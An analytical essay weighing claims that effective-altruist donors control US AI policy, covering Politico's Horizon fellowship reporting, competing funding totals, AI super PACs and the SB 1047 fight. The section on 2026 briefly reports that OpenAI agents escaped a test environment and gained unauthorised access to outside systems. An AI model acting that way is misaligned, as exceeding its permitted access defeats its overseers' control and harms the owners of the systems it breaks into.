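# Garrison Lovely's replies to the claim that effective-altruist money captured AI policy

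## The claim that effective-altruist donors control AI policy

Since 2023, journalists, venture capitalists and US officials have accused a small group of rich donors with ties to effective altruism (EA) of buying control over how the United States regulates artificial intelligence (AI). EA is a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. Part of it prioritizes catastrophic risks from AI, including existential risk (human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future). Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist in Brooklyn, argues instead that the AI industry has most of the money and usually gets its way.

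Lovely writes from the left. His newsletter, Obsolete, covers the political economy of AI, and his book of the same name came out in September 2026. He described its thesis in Complex Systems' *Cheap cognition and the end of practical obscurity, with Garrison Lovely*: a tiny group of people is trying to make everyone else obsolete, almost nobody wants this, and the public can stop it. In *Can Humanity Survive AI?*, a January 2024 cover story for the socialist magazine Jacobin, he wrote that he came across effective altruism in 2017, gave 10 to 20 percent of his income to global health and anti-factory-farming charities, and volunteered as a local organiser. He regarded the movement's AI wing "with some wariness" at the time, but has since taken grants from funders close to it.

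Effective altruism goes back to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill started a pledge to give at least a tenth of one's income to the most effective charities (Nolan and Forlini 2026, *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*). Early favourites were cheap ways of saving lives, such as mosquito nets. The movement's largest funder is Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in late 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy made AI safety a priority area in 2016, according to Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch*, and a year later it gave OpenAI $30 million.

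### The Horizon fellows

Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* gave the accusation its lasting form in October 2023. The article focused on the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that trains people with technical backgrounds and, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, helps them get one- or two-year posts in government and think tanks. Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for the first cohort. Each of the three lieutenants on AI legislation to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was drafting a plan to license AI developers, and his fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked in the Defense, Homeland Security and State departments and on two congressional committees that matter for AI rules.

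All this was legal. A 1970 statute lets nonprofits pay such salaries, and the American Association for the Advancement of Science also funds fellows in Congress. The ethics specialists whom Politico consulted objected to this funder paying for this work. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, thought that congressional fellows should not work on any issue in which their funder has policy interests, or draft bills or brief lawmakers where their backers might gain. Open Philanthropy's web page listed drafting legislation among the fellows' duties. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure and asked readers to imagine a pro-Israel lobby paying for foreign-policy staff through a supposedly arm's-length foundation.

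Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme pursued no particular policy goals, did not screen applicants for their views on long-term risk and did not steer fellows to particular offices. Mike Levine, speaking for Open Philanthropy, said the funder had played no active part in choosing, training or placing the fellows. The Senate offices that answered said senators and senior aides made the decisions.

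Zwetsloot did not say how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy, and Levine would not give a total beyond the first grant. Politico also found an August 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophic risks. The document makes the claim of complete neutrality harder to accept, but it doesn't prove a loyalty test, because Open Philanthropy also wrote in it that it valued "ideological diversity" and expected no particular worldview.

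The objections from Stretton and Skaggs hold even if nobody in the network profits. Stretton also described the AI industry as inserting its own staff into Congress, a description that depends on counting Open Philanthropy as part of the industry. There were grounds for suspicion because Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, an Open Philanthropy officer sat on Anthropic's board, and the funder's former chief executive was married to Anthropic's president. But Moskovitz promised to put any returns from Anthropic back into philanthropy, and Levine said that the board member had no financial stake in the company. Levine also argued that rules for the most advanced models would fall hardest on OpenAI and Anthropic. Critics such as Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, expected licensing to entrench those same companies.

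Politico's closest evidence that EA funding influenced the content of laws was an email. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, sent contacts a detailed licensing proposal and wrote that he had shared it with about forty congressional staffers. RAND, a think tank that much of Washington relies on, received $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy that month for work on AI risk and $10 million for biosecurity in May. RAND said the grants had no bearing on its recommendations. This is good evidence that people with EA funding had access and used it, but it falls well short of showing policy capture, in the sense of a private interest controlling public decisions.

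A second Politico report at the end of 2023, *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, made the stronger case. It reported that RAND had played a crucial role in drafting President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. One biosecurity researcher, who stayed anonymous for fear of angering funders, called the whole effort "an epic infiltration". Robin Hanson, an economist and former effective altruist, called the money for AI fellows and staff "overwhelmingly lopsided". Nancy Connell, a biosecurity researcher, said that superiors at a Johns Hopkins centre had pressed staff to frame problems as catastrophic to win Open Philanthropy grants. The centre denied that its work was directed toward existential threats. Alexander Berger, who ran Open Philanthropy, replied that experts disagreed about the risks and that people should weigh the arguments rather than dismiss them.

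The same report also contains plenty of evidence against the claim. Hanson had heard that the newcomers "were having trouble getting through" to policymakers. A researcher at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, cornered Representative Ted Lieu at a Capitol Hill screening and urged him to restrict open-source models, but Lieu would not commit. Politico attributed part of the movement's success to the near absence of organised opposition and noted that Meta and IBM were starting to provide some.

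### A billion dollars, and what it counts

Politico traced individual grants to specific staff positions, while Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, tried to account for funding across the whole field. She mapped hundreds of organisations concerned with existential risk and traced much of their money to a few donors: Moskovitz, the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn, the Ethereum creator Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, now in prison for fraud. She concluded that the movement was "top-down" rather than grassroots.

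Two earlier summaries of public data gave totals of $500 million and $883 million. Weiss-Blatt pointed out in a post on X that neither included $665 million held by the Future of Life Institute, and so put the total at "over $1 billion". By December 2024, in Techdirt's *2024*, she had raised the figure to $1.6 billion. According to a note to that essay, most of this comes from two sources. About $780 million is Open Philanthropy money from three grant categories that she treats as AI-safety funding under different names. The $665 million is a single gift of Shiba Inu tokens, a joke cryptocurrency, which the institute converted to dollars.

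Those two items make up about nine-tenths of the total. The second is a windfall that one organisation received, which doesn't show that it spent the money on policy. The first depends on which grants one counts; AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) puts Open Philanthropy's support for AI safety research at $336 million. So the map is decent evidence that a few people supply most of this field's money, but much weaker evidence of how much of that money went into changing laws, since it also counts technical research, student groups and YouTube channels. Later tallies are far higher, up to the $5.9 billion in a report that Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* calls deceptive.

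In November 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist then serving as President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, gave the map a much larger audience. He wrote on X about a "Doomer Industrial Complex" ("doomer" is a mostly hostile label for people who think advanced AI may cause a catastrophe). Roytburg (2025) reported in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* that Sacks cited Weiss-Blatt's research and used polling to argue that "propaganda money" had manufactured the American public's distrust of AI. Open Philanthropy replied that it supported nonpartisan work on risks that leaders in both parties recognised. Matthew Adelstein, a student who blogs about EA, told Roytburg that the hundreds of groups on the map shared a vocabulary but did not necessarily coordinate. He added that most people's worries about AI, such as cheating, bias and lost jobs, are not the ones the billionaires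 talk about.

Sacks's claim was broader than that of Politico's critics, who had worried about a few dozen well-placed staff and the officials who listened to them. Sacks was talking about the opinions of the whole country, and a list of grants cannot by itself show what caused those opinions. He kept to the theme after leaving the White House. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that by April 2026 he had launched his own AI super PAC, a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it gives nothing to candidates.

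### The attacks of 2026

In September 2026 critics shifted from attacking the donors to attacking the philosophy. The Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of trying to strong-arm the military, and his under secretary Emil Michael called its ideology "dangerous". Nolan and Forlini, who collected these remarks for Fortune, describe them as a way to discredit anxiety about AI before it becomes legislation. The remarks are almost worthless as evidence about who controls policy. If anything, they point away from capture, because the Pentagon's leaders were publicly denouncing the movement that had supposedly captured policy.

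The Stanford Review, a student publication, tried to supply the missing evidence of coordination. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026) starts on 21 July 2026, when OpenAI and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face disclosed that OpenAI's experimental agents had escaped a test environment and gained unauthorised access to outside systems. Two days later, Lieu introduced an AI Kill Switch Act. On 28 July, 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the government to slow the automation of AI research. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, had given the letter organisational support.

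Wang then traces the connections of Guidelight's two leaders. Page Hedley has had an EA Forum account since 2015 and was a director at Longview Philanthropy, which had received $17.9 million from Bankman-Fried's fund. Steven Adler gave to a political committee funded mostly by a group that Anthropic funds. Anthropic also ranks second among contributors to Lieu's 2025–26 campaign. That August, Pirate Wires (2026) had warned that far more money would come once AI employees could sell their shares and donate the proceeds.

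Some of this is well supported: the letter had professional organisers, and at least one had long-standing EA connections. But Hedley became director in 2024, after FTX had collapsed, so Bankman-Fried's money is weak evidence about Hedley. The seven-day timeline is equally consistent with a prepared campaign and with people reacting to alarming news. Lieu's case fits Wang's thesis poorly, because in-person lobbying did not persuade him in 2023, and in July 2026 he cited an AI system that had broken out and hacked a company. Wang's campaign-finance point deserves an answer, but it concerns donations from an AI company, not grants from Open Philanthropy.

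### Four claims under one name

By this point the accusation had come to contain at least four separate claims:

1. EA-linked donors outspend the people on the other side.
2. They control what becomes law.
3. They manufacture the public's fear of AI.
4. Nobody should trust the people they fund.

Accusers and some defenders shift between these claims, but each needs its own kind of evidence. Financial records can settle the claim about spending if everyone agrees on whom to compare the donors with. Raji compared them with civil-rights groups, and a comparison with Google or Meta might give a very different result. Evidence about control would come from which bills passed, in what form, and who wanted them.

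The donors could outspend their opponents and still fail to get laws passed. Hanson described roughly that situation in 2023, when their side had far more money but lawmakers found its visitors hard to relate to. The donors could also have influence without spending the most. RAND's $15 million would be a small sum in a fight with the technology industry, but a think tank can help draft an executive order without outspending anyone.

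Weiss-Blatt provides the best reason to distinguish between donors' spending and public fear. A summary of one issue of her newsletter, in Reletter's *AI PANIC*, refers to years of "human extinction" messages that "failed to resonate with the public". If she is right, the donors paid for many warnings that the public mostly ignored, which is hard to reconcile with how Sacks used her map. The donors could still have influenced a few dozen officials, which was Politico's worry all along.

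Trust is a separate question. Stretton's rule about fellows would apply even to a fellow whose memos were all accurate and whose senator's bill died in committee. The same applies to journalism. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* found that EA-linked donors were paying the salaries of reporters at Bloomberg, TIME and the Guardian through the Tarbell fellowship. Readers have good reason to want to know that, but they still have to check a given story to find out whether it is true.

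Lovely does not appear to have replied to Politico or to Sacks by name, so his answer has to be inferred from his general writing. He came closest to a direct reply in the Jacobin cover story, in response to Raji, whom Politico quoted in both of its reports. She told him that much of the bad blood between researchers on present-day harms and those on existential risk arose because "one side has just way more money and power". Lovely acknowledged that safety funding had grown quickly and that he could find no comparable figure for her side, but wrote that industry spends far more than civil society in either camp.

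Lovely also partly agreed with Raji. She suspected that technology giants, if they had to be cast as villains, would prefer the danger to be abstract and distant. Lovely found this far more plausible than the theory that they want people to think their products could kill everyone. His view on who controls policy shows in his coverage of SB 1047, the California AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. Jacobin ran his article under a summary that attributed the veto to an industry pressure campaign. Neither argument answers Stretton's objection to funder-paid staff working on bills, which would apply however much more the industry spent than the donors.

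## Safety funding compared with industry lobbying

In his January 2024 Jacobin cover story, Lovely argued that civil society "is dwarfed by industry spending". He wrote that AI safety start-ups and nonprofits had received $144 million in 2022, four times the 2020 amount. He compared this with roughly $94 million of US lobbying on AI in the first quarter of 2023, according to the research group OpenSecrets, and €113 million that technology firms had spent on lobbying the European Union. In August 2024 he quoted the passage in Obsolete's *The Tech Industry is the Biggest Blocker to Meaningful AI Safety Regulations*, adding that industry had "way more money and armies of seasoned lobbyists".

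Even at face value, the American figures show only a moderate lead for industry. At $94 million a quarter, the industry figure would total $376 million a year, about 2.6 times the safety figure. Also, neither figure measures what the argument is about.

### What the Jacobin figures count

The $94 million figure overstates spending on AI lobbying. According to a 2024 TIME article that Espiritdescali reposted, OpenSecrets searched lobbyists' quarterly filings for "artificial intelligence" or "AI". Lobbyists do not have to divide their spending by issue, so a company that mentions AI once can have its whole lobbying budget counted. Public Citizen's *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC* confirms that OpenSecrets' full-year 2023 total of $957 million was what the groups spent on all issues.

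The quarterly figure also seems to include lobbying on issues other than AI. The Internet Patrol, summarising the OpenSecrets analysis, credited General Motors with $5.5 million of AI lobbying that quarter, more than Meta or Alphabet. But Politico Pro's *Companies leaping into AI lobbying fray* (2023) lists General Motors among the quarter's ten biggest spenders on lobbying of any kind. The $5.5 million is almost certainly the company's total lobbying spending for the quarter, including lobbying about cars.

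Much of this money didn't come from technology companies either. Public Citizen found that they hired about 20 percent of the lobbyists who worked on AI in 2023, while banks, hospitals, carmakers, unions and advocacy groups hired many of the others. If spending was proportional to the number of lobbyists, tech's share of the $376 million would be about $75 million, roughly half the safety figure. Corporations of all kinds and their trade groups hired 85 percent of the lobbyists, so their share would be about $320 million. Lovely's ratio therefore depends heavily on whether "industry" means technology companies or American business in general.

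The safety figure is off in the opposite direction because, like Weiss-Blatt's total, it includes technical research. Excluding that research would widen the gap in political money beyond 2.6 to 1. Safety funding totals can also include money from government and industry. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* puts AI safety grants at $111.2 million for 2024, including $10 million from the US National Science Foundation and $9.9 million from OpenAI's own research grants.

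The European number is the least useful of the three. It covers 651 companies and associations lobbying on any of the EU's digital policies, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobby power in Brussels continues to grow* (2023). Lovely accurately called it tech lobbying, but it overstates what the industry spent lobbying on AI, and it has no bearing on who controls Washington or Sacramento. The same researchers' figure for 2025 is €151 million, according to Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025).

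Registered lobbying allows a more direct comparison. The Future of Life Institute spent $50,000 on it in the first quarter of 2023, according to The Internet Patrol. TIME reported that the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of a prominent safety nonprofit, spent $80,000 in all of 2023, while the largest technology companies each spent more than $10 million. Each of those companies therefore outspent the fund by more than a hundred to one. The companies' totals include lobbying on subjects unrelated to AI, but the gap is so wide that Lovely's wording was fair on this measure.

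Politico's critics could reply that lobbying forms omit the spending they complained about, such as Horizon fellows' salaries and the RAND grants. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre, received over $100 million from Open Philanthropy, according to Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research*. That is more than OpenSecrets' first-quarter total, although the centre received it over several years and spent it on research. Companies also have spending that the forms omit. TurbineOne, a defence company, works with a lobbying firm on its AI messaging but doesn't have to disclose the fees, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*.

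### Leading the Future and its link to OpenAI

Since 2025, much of the fight over AI policy has moved into elections, where donations are easier to trace. Leading the Future, a super PAC that took its first large donations in August 2025, wants a single federal framework for AI that would override stronger state rules. Its main backers are Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), the venture capital firm that led the campaign against SB 1047. The super PAC funds Think Big, which spends on Democratic races, and American Mission, which spends on Republican ones. An affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI, runs issue campaigns and does not have to name its donors.

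In September 2026, Lovely wrote in Obsolete that Brockman had given this network $25 million, on top of $25 million to President Trump's super PAC the year before. Other accounts put the gift to Leading the Future at $12.5 million or $50 million, but the figures are compatible. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page in a tracker of political money, lists two donations of $12.5 million on 12 September 2025, one from Brockman and one from his wife, Anna, so Lovely's figure is the couple's total. The $50 million figure comes from a reader's comment at Transformer and refers to what the couple pledged, half of which had not appeared in the filings. It is easy to confuse with the sum of their two $25 million gifts, only one of which went to Leading the Future.

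Unpaid pledges may also help explain why the network's announced totals are so much larger than those in its filings. It claimed to have raised $125 million by the end of 2025, but NOTUS found $50.3 million in the super PAC's report for that year. In April 2026 it claimed more than $140 million for the super PAC and its affiliates, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) adds only $25.2 million for the first quarter of that year, nearly all from a16z. Build American AI's undisclosed receipts could account for some of the gap.

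Lovely mainly wanted to know whether OpenAI was behind the network. The company told WIRED that it had no corporate affiliation with Leading the Future or Build American AI and had given them no funding or other support. In June 2026 it added that the Brockmans had acted in a personal capacity and that it neither directed the super PAC nor had visibility into its operations. Lovely contrasted these statements with reporting on the group's origins. The Wall Street Journal had reported that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, took part in the early conversations with Brockman and a16z's head of government affairs. WIRED reported that Lehane "helped set up" the group, though he told the magazine that he was no longer involved in the group's daily work or decisions.

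Lovely also cited a text message in which Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, referred to OpenAI as a funder. OpenAI again denied being one. Dave Kasten, an AI policy strategist in Washington, wrote that congressional offices routinely say "OpenAI wants" and then describe what Leading the Future wants. Brockman had told WIRED that his political donations served OpenAI's mission.

This is good evidence that OpenAI's leaders helped create the network and that people in Washington treat it as theirs. It is weaker evidence for Lovely's conclusion that the executives are deliberately "putting layers between the company and dirty tricks" done on its behalf. He asks whether Lehane or Brockman ever told the group to stop, and he considers the apparent lack of such an order significant. But he has no document or witness showing that either man approved the tactics.

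The tactics are better documented. A marketing agency working for Build American AI offered influencers $5,000 per TikTok video to present Chinese AI as a threat. The people it approached included Taylor Lorenz, a journalist who covers influencers in politics. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an industry watchdog, found that the group was paying a contractor that used AI "journalists" to smear the industry's critics. Leading the Future blamed an outside vendor and said it had ended the relationship.

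Lorenz and Johnston later connected Build American AI to two accounts on X that posed as enemies, "Doomers are dumb" and "John Doomer". "John Doomer" posted a picture of an assault rifle two weeks before an attack on OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. People associated with the super PAC had blamed that sort of language for attacks on Altman. If the connection is right, the accounts were astroturf, a paid campaign made to look like spontaneous opinion, and they imitated the industry's opponents as well as its supporters.

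### Public First Action and the missing donors

The safety side built its own network in response. Public First Action, a nonprofit with three super PACs, is led by two former congressmen, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart. At the end of June 2026 it said it had raised more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic itself had given $20 million, at most a quarter of that total. Citation Needed's *Public First* nevertheless describes the network as funded chiefly by Anthropic, and says critics suspect the company wants rules that suit its business.

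Who gave the rest is mostly unknown. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* reported that Anthropic had barred the use of its $20 million to influence federal elections. Public First Action had nevertheless passed at least $5.5 million to its super PACs, so that money must have come from other donors, and the group would not name them. (Anthropic's gift could still have helped, by paying for other work and freeing those donors' money for campaigns.)

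Some people gave directly to the super PACs, so their names appear in the filings. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave $1 million, and five other Anthropic employees together gave about $2.2 million. Michael Cohen, an AI researcher at Berkeley who gave $500,000, told Transformer that the "OpenAI/a16z PAC" had particularly motivated him.

Build American AI also hides its donors, and Leading the Future gave it $5 million in 2025. But Transformer pointed out that Leading the Future's super PAC discloses all its donors, while Public First Action was, at the time, the only AI group of its kind sending anonymous money into super PACs. This is awkward for a movement that asks AI companies to be more open. Because the donations are anonymous, nobody outside Public First Action can tell how much of the remaining $60 million came from Moskovitz, from people made rich by Anthropic or from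 donors with no tie to effective altruism.

### The comparison for 2025 and 2026

More recent figures allow a fairer comparison than Lovely could make in 2024. For lobbying, *Capitol Hill Climbing* (cainhillier, 2026) gives a 2025 total for eight of the largest technology firms, and Fortune (2026) reports a count by Issue One, a political reform group, that covers 11 companies. For elections, Citation Needed puts the Leading the Future network's receipts at $80.8 million, but this seems to count $5 million twice, because NOTUS found that most of Think Big's money in 2025 had come from Leading the Future. The table subtracts that $5 million. Nobody appears to publish a total for AI policy grants alone, so the table's last row also includes research.

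| Money | Period | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal lobbying by eight large tech firms, all issues | 2025 | $71 million | cainhillier |
| Federal lobbying by 11 tech companies, all issues | January–March 2026 | $20 million | Fortune |
| Leading the Future network, receipts | To December 2026 | About $76 million | Citation Needed |
| Leading the Future network, spending on races | To December 2026 | $37.6 million | Citation Needed |
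| Public First Action, announced receipts, including Anthropic's $20 million | To 30 June 2026 | More than $80 million | Axios |
| Public First super PACs, spending on races | To October 2026 | $23.3 million | Citation Needed |
| AI safety grants, research and policy together | 2024 | $111.2 million | *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* |

"Dwarfed" is still accurate for registered lobbying. The two safety groups with known figures spent tens of thousands of dollars in 2023, and would need to have grown several hundredfold since then to match the eight firms. Anthropic is harder to place, because it counts as industry here but also pays for the safety side's election work. It spent $1.6 million on federal lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, compared with OpenAI's $1 million, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026).

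The word no longer fits election spending. Public First Action's announced receipts are about as large as the money in Leading the Future's filings, though well short of the $140 million that Leading the Future announced. An article posted by Ted Lieu's office put spending through the end of June at $24 million for Leading the Future and $20 million for Public First Action. In the later figures in the table, Leading the Future leads by about 1.6 to 1, but the figures for its side cover two more months. In the New York House race where both networks spent most heavily, the safety side spent more, with $13.2 million for Alex Bores against $8.2 million to defeat him.

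The industry has other committees, however, including two super PACs backed by Meta. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026), an anonymous tracker, put them at $45 million and $20 million, although by late June Meta had spent only $1.9 million on the races the tracker covered.

Lovely's original comparison, between all safety grants and AI lobbying, now gives the weakest support for his claim. Bloomberg Government counted almost $130 million in fees to outside lobbying firms for AI-related work in 2025, about 1.2 times the value of safety grants in 2024. That count excludes companies' in-house lobbyists, but it includes fees for other issues listed on the same forms and money from groups at odds with AI companies, such as the record industry. Individual grants have also become much larger. In July 2026 Pirate Wires reported that Coefficient Giving had committed $160 million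 to an organisation called Resolution, more than the whole field received in 2022 by Lovely's figure. The grant was for research, so it is weak evidence about lobbying, but it belongs in any comparison that includes research grants.

Lovely also mentioned the hundreds of billions of dollars that investors were putting into AI. Nobody disputes that the industry has more money, and wealth brings influence that doesn't appear in lobbying disclosures. But most of that investment goes to chips and data centres, so it doesn't belong in a comparison of safety funding with industry lobbying.

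### The accusers' larger totals

The critics' biggest numbers have the same fault as Lovely's $94 million, on a larger scale. According to the Compact (2026) essay that Pirate Wires republished in July, six grantmakers aligned with effective altruism "deployed $1.25 billion" in 2025. That figure isn't limited to AI. The essay attacks effective altruism as a whole, and funders of this kind also pay for global health and animal welfare. The $1.25 billion is at most an upper limit on what the six spent on AI policy that year, and probably far above the actual amount.

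The Bull Moose Project's total is harder to interpret. The New York Post, as Pixel Envy quotes it, reported that a network centred on Coefficient Giving had "already spent $5.9 billion", with no dates or breakdown by cause. At the 2025 rate in Compact's essay, all six grantmakers would take almost five years to give that much across every cause they support. The total is also more than 17 times the $336 million that AlgorithmWatch attributed to Open Philanthropy's AI safety research. It must therefore include a lot of spending outside AI policy.

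The same report's figure of $611 million in donations is more closely tied to politics, but it combines gifts to candidates, dark money groups and AI safety organisations such as the Future of Life Institute. Of the candidates, 99.8 percent were Democrats. A gift to a Democratic campaign might have nothing to do with AI, so the total doesn't measure spending on AI laws. Pixel Envy adds that much of the report concerns Anthropic and its executives, which makes it partly a tally of an AI company's political money.

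Neither the Bull Moose Project nor the Post's main source was neutral. The project shares an address with, and has financial ties to, the Conservative Partnership Institute, which Trump's former chief of staff oversees. The Post also quoted Leamer on the harm done by "AI doomerism" without telling readers who funds Build American AI.

The critics have a stronger case about future funding. The Bull Moose report counts another $37.8 billion in public pledges, and Compact's essay cites the Anthropic founders' promise to give away 80 percent of their wealth once the company goes public. Donors could spend all of this money on other causes, such as malaria nets, but 1 percent of the $37.8 billion would be $378 million, about as much as the $376 million a year that Lovely's lobbying figure implied for all American groups that mentioned AI.

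## Whether safety groups controlled legislation in Sacramento and Washington

The fate of bills is better evidence of control than budgets are, and most of Lovely's evidence comes from one bill, SB 1047. Lovely never set out his argument formally, but it would be that if safety donors had captured AI policy, a binding safety law would have passed. The industry opposed such a law and it failed, so the donors had not captured policy. He came closest to saying this in August 2024 in Obsolete, where he wrote that meaningful federal safety rules weren't coming any time soon and that representatives beholden to lobbyists stood in the way. He also quoted a May 2024 Politico report that industry lobbyists were gaining the upper hand in Washington. Politico had published its article on the Horizon fellows seven months earlier.

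The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but the argument covers only statutes. Presidents and agencies can make binding rules without a legislative vote. A group can also write much of a bill and still see the governor veto it, which is roughly what happened in California.

### Who wrote SB 1047

SB 1047 applied to any developer doing business in California, but it covered only AI models that cost at least $100 million to train and used more computing power than any known model. Developers would have to give "reasonable assurance" that such a model would not cause a catastrophe, meaning a mass-casualty event or at least $500 million in damage (Lovely 2024, *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*, The Nation). They would also have to be able to shut the model down in an emergency. Under the final version, a company could owe damages and penalties if its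 model caused a disaster and its safeguards had fallen short of industry best practice or government standards, according to Jacobin's *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy*.

The case for capture starts with how the bill was drafted. Pirate Wires (2024) reported in July that the Center for AI Safety, which had received about $10 million from Open Philanthropy, had set up a lobbying arm partly because Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, had contacted it. The lobbying arm then co-sponsored the bill and helped draft it. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, had also co-founded Gray Swan, a company whose compliance tools seemed well suited to the audits the bill would require.

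Gray Swan (2024) replied six days later that it had no position on the bill and would not design products to satisfy the bill's audit rules. Hendrycks said he would divest and stay on as an unpaid adviser, according to Fortune (2024). That resolved most of the financial conflict, though only after Pirate Wires had made it public. The conflict is relevant to Hendrycks's motives, but it is little evidence of who controlled the outcome.

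Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, went further in *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*. He argued that the center had drafted the bill "in all but name" and that effective altruists had influenced Wiener for years. As evidence, he cited about $5 million that Open Philanthropy had given to groups that want more homes built, including $500,000 to one that sponsored one of Wiener's housing bills. This is weak evidence about AI, because Wiener already championed building more homes and, by Pirate Wires' account, he approached the center.

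Lovely acknowledged in Obsolete that the safety community had helped craft the bill and that the center's lobbying arm was "a co-author". According to Astral Codex Ten, a blog sympathetic to the movement, its author's former girlfriend once explained AI risk to Wiener, after working out her pitch in the car on the way. The same post credits Economic Security Project Action, a progressive nonprofit from outside the movement, with the bill's plan for a public computing cluster.

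Both sides agree that safety groups shaped the proposal, but the groups had much less control over what happened to it next. According to Ball, the center had earlier proposed strict rules for models trained with more than 10²³ operations, roughly the level of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. SB 1047 exempted every model known at the time. In August its supporters, fearing a veto, weakened it again. They dropped a proposed regulatory agency, lowered the standard from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care", and stopped the attorney general from seeking penalties unless a model had caused catastrophic harm or posed an imminent risk.

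Anthropic had asked for that last change. It got most of what it wanted but failed to make audits optional or weaken the whistleblower protections. A movement that controlled policy would not have had to give up enforcement powers, least of all in negotiations with a company that critics consider part of the same network.

### Lovely's answers to the bill's opponents

Lovely blamed much of the opposition on false claims, especially from a16z. He argued this in *The Nation* and then, with the newsletter Transformer, in *Lies and deception*.

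The firm told readers that developers would have to "certify that their AI models cannot be used to cause harm". Under the bill's text, reasonable assurance did not mean "full certainty or practical certainty", so Lovely is right. The later change to "reasonable care" made the firm's claim even less accurate. Ball made the better objection that officials would set "nebulous" guidelines and that developers would be liable for crimes other people committed with their models. A company can't know in advance exactly what a court will consider reasonable, though that is true of negligence law in general.

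a16z also claimed that the shutdown rule would kill open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and modify. A developer has no way to switch off a copy on someone else's computer. Wiener said the bill had never required developers to keep that power over modified models outside their control, and he amended it to make this "crystal clear". Lovely's verdict holds for the amended text. It is shakier for the earlier draft, because he relied on Wiener's account of what the rule meant, and the need for an amendment suggests that the wording had been easy to misread.

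Ball also made an argument about open source that didn't depend on the shutdown rule. He thought liability would make it riskier to release a powerful model, and that open-source developers might find official guidelines impossible to follow, as he said they already did with some federal recommendations. Lovely doesn't answer this argument in either of his articles.

The venture capital firm a16z presented itself as the defender of "little tech". Lovely replied that the bill only covered models costing $100 million or more, and that the firm had invested in OpenAI and Facebook. He is right that small companies would have had no direct duties. But Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had argued that start-ups would suffer indirectly if big companies stopped releasing the open-source models they build on. Lovely quoted this argument, but the $100 million threshold doesn't answer it.

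Founders organised by Y Combinator, a start-up incubator, wrote that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse. This was false, since the bill reserved criminal liability for people who intentionally lied to the government. Lovely and Transformer then went too far by accusing a16z of misleading people when it warned of "civil and in some cases criminal liability". They said "this liability" applied only to intentional liars, but that was true only of the criminal liability. Civil liability for catastrophes was the core of the bill, as Lovely wrote elsewhere.

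They also rejected a16z's complaint that AI experts had played no serious part in the drafting. Their main example was Hendrycks. Citing him answers the complaint but also confirms the involvement that Pirate Wires had found suspicious.

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor often called the "godmother of AI", wrote in Fortune that the bill's "kill switch" would devastate open-source developers. a16z had invested in her billion-dollar AI start-up, and Lovely pointed out that neither the magazine nor the members of Congress who cited her mentioned this. His complaint about disclosure is fair, but his description of her as "parroting" the firm is harder to support, because academics across the University of California made the same claim in an open letter. Regardless of who funded her company, her claim about the shutdown rule was wrong under the amended text.

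Eight California Democrats in Congress, led by Zoe Lofgren, then asked Governor Newsom to veto the bill. They wrote that it required companies to follow voluntary guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology that did not yet exist. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, a youth group that co-sponsored the bill, answered that the guidance did exist and that the bill did not require anyone to follow it.

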